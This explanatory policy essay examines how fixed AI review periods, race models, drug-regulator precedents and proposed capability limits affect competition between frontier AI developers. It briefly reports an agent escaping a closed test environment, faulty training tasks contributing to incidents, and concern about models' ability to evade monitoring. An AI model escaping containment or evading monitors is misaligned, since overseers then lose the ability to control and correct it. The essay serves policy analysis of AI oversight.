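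Equal review periods don't guarantee equal waits. If examiners can handle only one model at a time, they start reviewing B's model on day 30 and finish on day 60, and A's lead grows to 30 days. A government that wants a neutral rule therefore needs enough staff to review rivals' models at the same time. The government can also disrupt the competition between developers after release, as when export controls took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days while competing models stayed on sale.

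### Why racing teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind of rivalry. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The risk therefore depends only on the winner's level of safety.

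A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

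If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. The leader can take full precautions if it is far ahead, but it skips some when a rival is close behind.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
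|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more teams and more hostility between them. When skill matters much more and each team knows only its own capability, however, extra teams can lower the risk, because the weak teams that would take chances are less likely to win. More surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when more is known about the teams' capabilities. A government that published each developer's progress through review would help outsiders check for favouritism, but it might also show the leading developer how close its rivals were.

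When teams know their own capability, the most capable one wins in equilibrium, however much they all skimp on safety, and it would also win if they all took full precautions. Racing therefore adds risk without changing who wins, and the leader would lose nothing under a rule that held every team to the same standard. The shared 30-day wait is such a rule for testing time.

The model covers a single race for one prize, but AI developers release new systems every few weeks. A compulsory wait also can't make a developer careful during the months of training that come before the wait.

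*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large shared danger may not slow competitors down. In standard investment theory, a company should delay a risky, irreversible step, and should delay longer if a mistake would be worse. But in a race where the winner gains a large advantage, the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. In this model, the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. If this is right, governments can't count on developers' fear of disaster to make them wait.

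### When regulating a race helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when outside rules improve the outcome of a race between AI developers. In their model, a developer that skips safety work moves v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever behaviour brings larger gains.

The results are simplest when a large prize is close. Two careful or two careless developers each get half the prize on average, but the careless ones get it sooner and keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off being careful if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently if p is above 1 − 1/v. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so careful behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

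If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is below 33%, the developers do better by hurrying, and a rule that slows them lowers their combined gains. When it is above 78%, they are careful without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful, but competition makes them careless, so regulation helps.

A release review would probably slow developers less than this. If a model takes 150 days to develop and a review adds 30, a developer that skips the review is 1.2 times as fast, and the thresholds are 17% and 72%.

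The lower threshold of 17% tolerates far too much risk of disaster because the calculation counts only what the developers gain and lose. If every dollar a developer lost in a disaster came with nine dollars of harm to other people, the lower threshold would fall to a tenth of that, just under 2%. The upper threshold would stay at 72%, since developers who don't pay for that harm have no new reason to be careful. Regulation would then help at almost any risk below 72%.

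Han and colleagues also found that this range widens as more developers join, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one. When the prize is far off, they found that developers are sometimes more cautious than is best for them as a group, and would gain from less monitoring. A government using their model therefore has to judge how close the prize is, and AI developers themselves disagree about that.

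Neither model uses data on real developers. They are useful for checking whether an argument about racing is logically consistent, but a legislature can't use their percentages to decide how many days a review period should last.

### Letting developers earn a shorter review

Unequal review times don't always make developers compete to avoid testing. Suppose developer A submits its model 20 days before developer B. The standard review lasts 30 days, but any developer can cut it to 10 by handing over the test results required by a published list, in a form that examiners can check. If only B does this, both release on day 30 and A loses its lead. If both do it, A releases on day 10 and B on day 30, so A keeps its lead. Both models also come out 20 days sooner than under the standard review, and examiners start with better evidence.

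Developers will prepare the evidence only if doing so takes less than the 20 days it saves or can overlap with training. The shorter review must also be open to every developer on the same terms, because if officials grant it as a favour, developers will again compete over access.

Secret tests, and full 30-day reviews for a few models picked at random, would discourage developers from training a model just to pass the listed tests. It is harder to discourage them from hiding bad results, because a worrying result should lead to a longer review, and an honest developer would then wait longer than one that hides the problem. The rule would need a penalty for concealment that is much harsher than a 20-day delay.

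### What an American clock can't reach

If the United States requires a review before a model can be sold there, that requirement can cover foreign developers that want American customers. But it can't prevent those developers from releasing the model everywhere else, or a foreign government from building one for its army. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, pointed out that a military model could put people everywhere at risk without being sold in America.

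Published weights leave a larger gap in review, because Americans can download a model that its developer never submitted. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis, the company's head, warned in July that open models beyond any government's control could have today's dangerous cyber capabilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months. That month, President Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI, which made Chinese limits on exporting such models look less likely.

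A fixed review period before release also doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) found three such models in charts that Anthropic published in December. They dated from August, September and November, and the last was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November. Longer reviews could widen the gap between internal and public models, because a developer that can't sell a model yet can still use it to build the next one.

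A government could instead start the review period at the end of training, for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold at that level would have missed them.

### What 30 days costs against China

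When President Trump postponed the May executive order, he said he was worried that it might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and rejects the general view behind this worry, which is that a country should avoid rules that slow its own frontier AI and try to slow its competitors'. The paper argues that this view has severe problems even for someone who accepts much of the thinking behind it and cares only about the national interest.

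The gap between American and Chinese models has varied. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, within six weeks of Fable 5's launch. Kahn reported that the model almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, much sooner than many people had expected. Six weeks understates the American lead, because outside testers had used Fable 5 for weeks before its launch and Kimi K3 still wasn't quite as good. In December the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest public American ones.

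If American developers lead in public releases by 120 days, a 30-day review that only they face cuts the lead to 90 days. If they lead by six weeks, the review cuts it to 12 days. The reduction happens only once, because each later American model is delayed by the same 30 days.

The loss can grow if a review slows development as well as release. The White House framework limits employees' access to a model while the government examines it. If a developer released six models a year and each review delayed the next model by 10 days, the developer would fall another 60 days behind schedule every year. A government worried about China should therefore let developers keep working on an isolated copy of the model during the review. This may do more for the American lead than cutting the review from 30 days to 20. The developer's own use of the model still needs safeguards.

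A later American release may also delay Chinese developers. Many observers suspected that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, a method called distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into whether Chinese companies were copying American AI. If the suspicion is right, Moonshot couldn't start copying a model until it had access to it, so each 30-day delay would delay Moonshot by part of that time. But observers also suggested that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips, in which case its progress would depend less on American release dates.

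American companies would still lose some foreign sales to a rival that released first. The loss to national security is smaller, because the US government can get early access to the most capable American models during the review.

### Whether drug regulators compete on speed

A 2012 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, led by Nicholas Downing, found that the FDA took a median of 303 days to complete its first review of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, compared with 352 in Canada and 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Of the 190 drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% reached the United States first. The FDA had more reviewers and fixed review goals, and companies may have applied there first, so these differences don't show that the agencies were competing.

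Competition between countries is better documented within Europe. For many drugs, a company can choose which national agency does the main review and collects the fees, and other countries are then expected to accept the result. In *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), John Abraham and Graham Lewis argued that agencies competed for these reviews by approving drugs faster, and that this threatened the quality of their reviews. If AI developers could choose their examiner, governments would face the same pressure to approve releases faster.

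Politicians also compare regulators. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the FDA. *The Washington Post* reported that the White House chief of staff told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the vaccine by the end of 11 December or resign. Hahn called this account of the conversation untrue, but the FDA authorised the vaccine that evening. The European agency moved its meeting from 29 December to 21 December. The hurry was easy to defend because the vaccine worked and thousands of people were dying every day. The episode also shows that regulators can bring forward a published timetable within days once another country has acted.

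Other countries often follow the FDA instead of competing with it. Many regulators rely heavily on its decisions, as Kahn noted. This saves them from repeating the work but also spreads the FDA's mistakes. An American AI review could become a world standard in the same way if other governments found it demanding enough to trust. A five-day review would be less likely to earn that trust.

### How much being first is worth

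Being first to market helps a drug less than companies' rush to launch suggests. *Pharma's First-to-Market Advantage* (2014), by Myoung Cha and Flora Yu of McKinsey, puts the average advantage at about six percentage points of market share ten years after launch. A later drug can overcome that advantage if it is better or better marketed. The ulcer drug Tagamet went on sale in the United States in 1977, six years before Zantac, but Zantac overtook it before the end of the 1980s.

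AI models have much shorter commercial lives than drugs, so a month's delay matters more. Suppose a model earns most of its money during the 60 days before a rival releases a better one. If only the first model has to wait 30 days, it loses half of that period. If the rival's model has to wait 30 days too, the first still gets its full 60 days. When a rule imposes the same wait on every developer it covers, a developer therefore loses mainly because its revenue comes later and because competitors outside the rule don't have to wait.

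### Hassabis's standards body

If uneven waits cause the trouble, one answer is a common rule for every frontier developer. Hassabis proposed one in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A new American standards body, funded mostly by the industry, would test frontier models with help from government laboratories. It would be patterned on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

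At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could cover foreign and open models as well as American closed ones, but less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The reviewing body would update its tests about once a quarter and eventually write its own secret tests. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger was serious enough.

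Like the executive order, the plan doesn't say what happens if a review isn't finished within 30 days. Once passing became compulsory, an unfinished review would presumably keep the model off the American market, as it does with a drug.

The proposal was popular with the industry. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release and a US-led system. Amodei preferred an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models.

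Critics focused on FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, identified at least 13 firms that deserved the label in the first year, but FINRA had applied it to none.

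Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but he wanted a clear plan for making it compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. A voluntary wait binds only the developers that accept it. If developer A finishes its model 20 days before developer B but submits it for a 30-day review, and B skips the review, B releases 10 days before A.

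### Limits on capability instead of time

In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a rule with no fixed review period. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for agreed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a closed test environment.

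The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own figures, although he acknowledged that they showed competitors more clearly where it stood. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, this kind of openness increases the danger. They also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Developers can hardly keep to a common limit without some shared measurement.

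A capability limit covers internal models, which a fixed wait before release doesn't. But unlike a wait of the same length for everyone, it can change developers' positions in the race. Suppose developer A reaches the limit on day 0 and developer B on day 20. If the limit rises for everyone on day 90, both resume that day and A has lost its lead. In the Armstrong model, two rivals are least careful when they are that close. If each developer may instead pass the limit once its own safeguards are good enough, A can keep its lead by getting better at safety. Pachocki's version is closer to this second approach, since developers would hold back until their own ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone.

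Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but objected to limits based on perplexity alone. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage when it improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 at predicting text, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explained, a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

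Kaplan also thought a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the score looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on the first stage alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argued in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of the development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

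Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the text, which leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a developer that broke it, but it is too harsh on the principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several. The article also quoted a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but preferred it to counting computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount.

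Hassabis's plan sets a review deadline and provides for an examiner but covers only releases, while the OpenAI proposal covers internal models but has neither. A government could combine them by requiring developers to report when a model passes a published capability level, whether or not they plan to release it. A 30-day review, the same for every developer, would start on the date the model passes that level. The rule would still not cover foreign developers with no American customers. Covering them would require an agreement with their governments, including China's.
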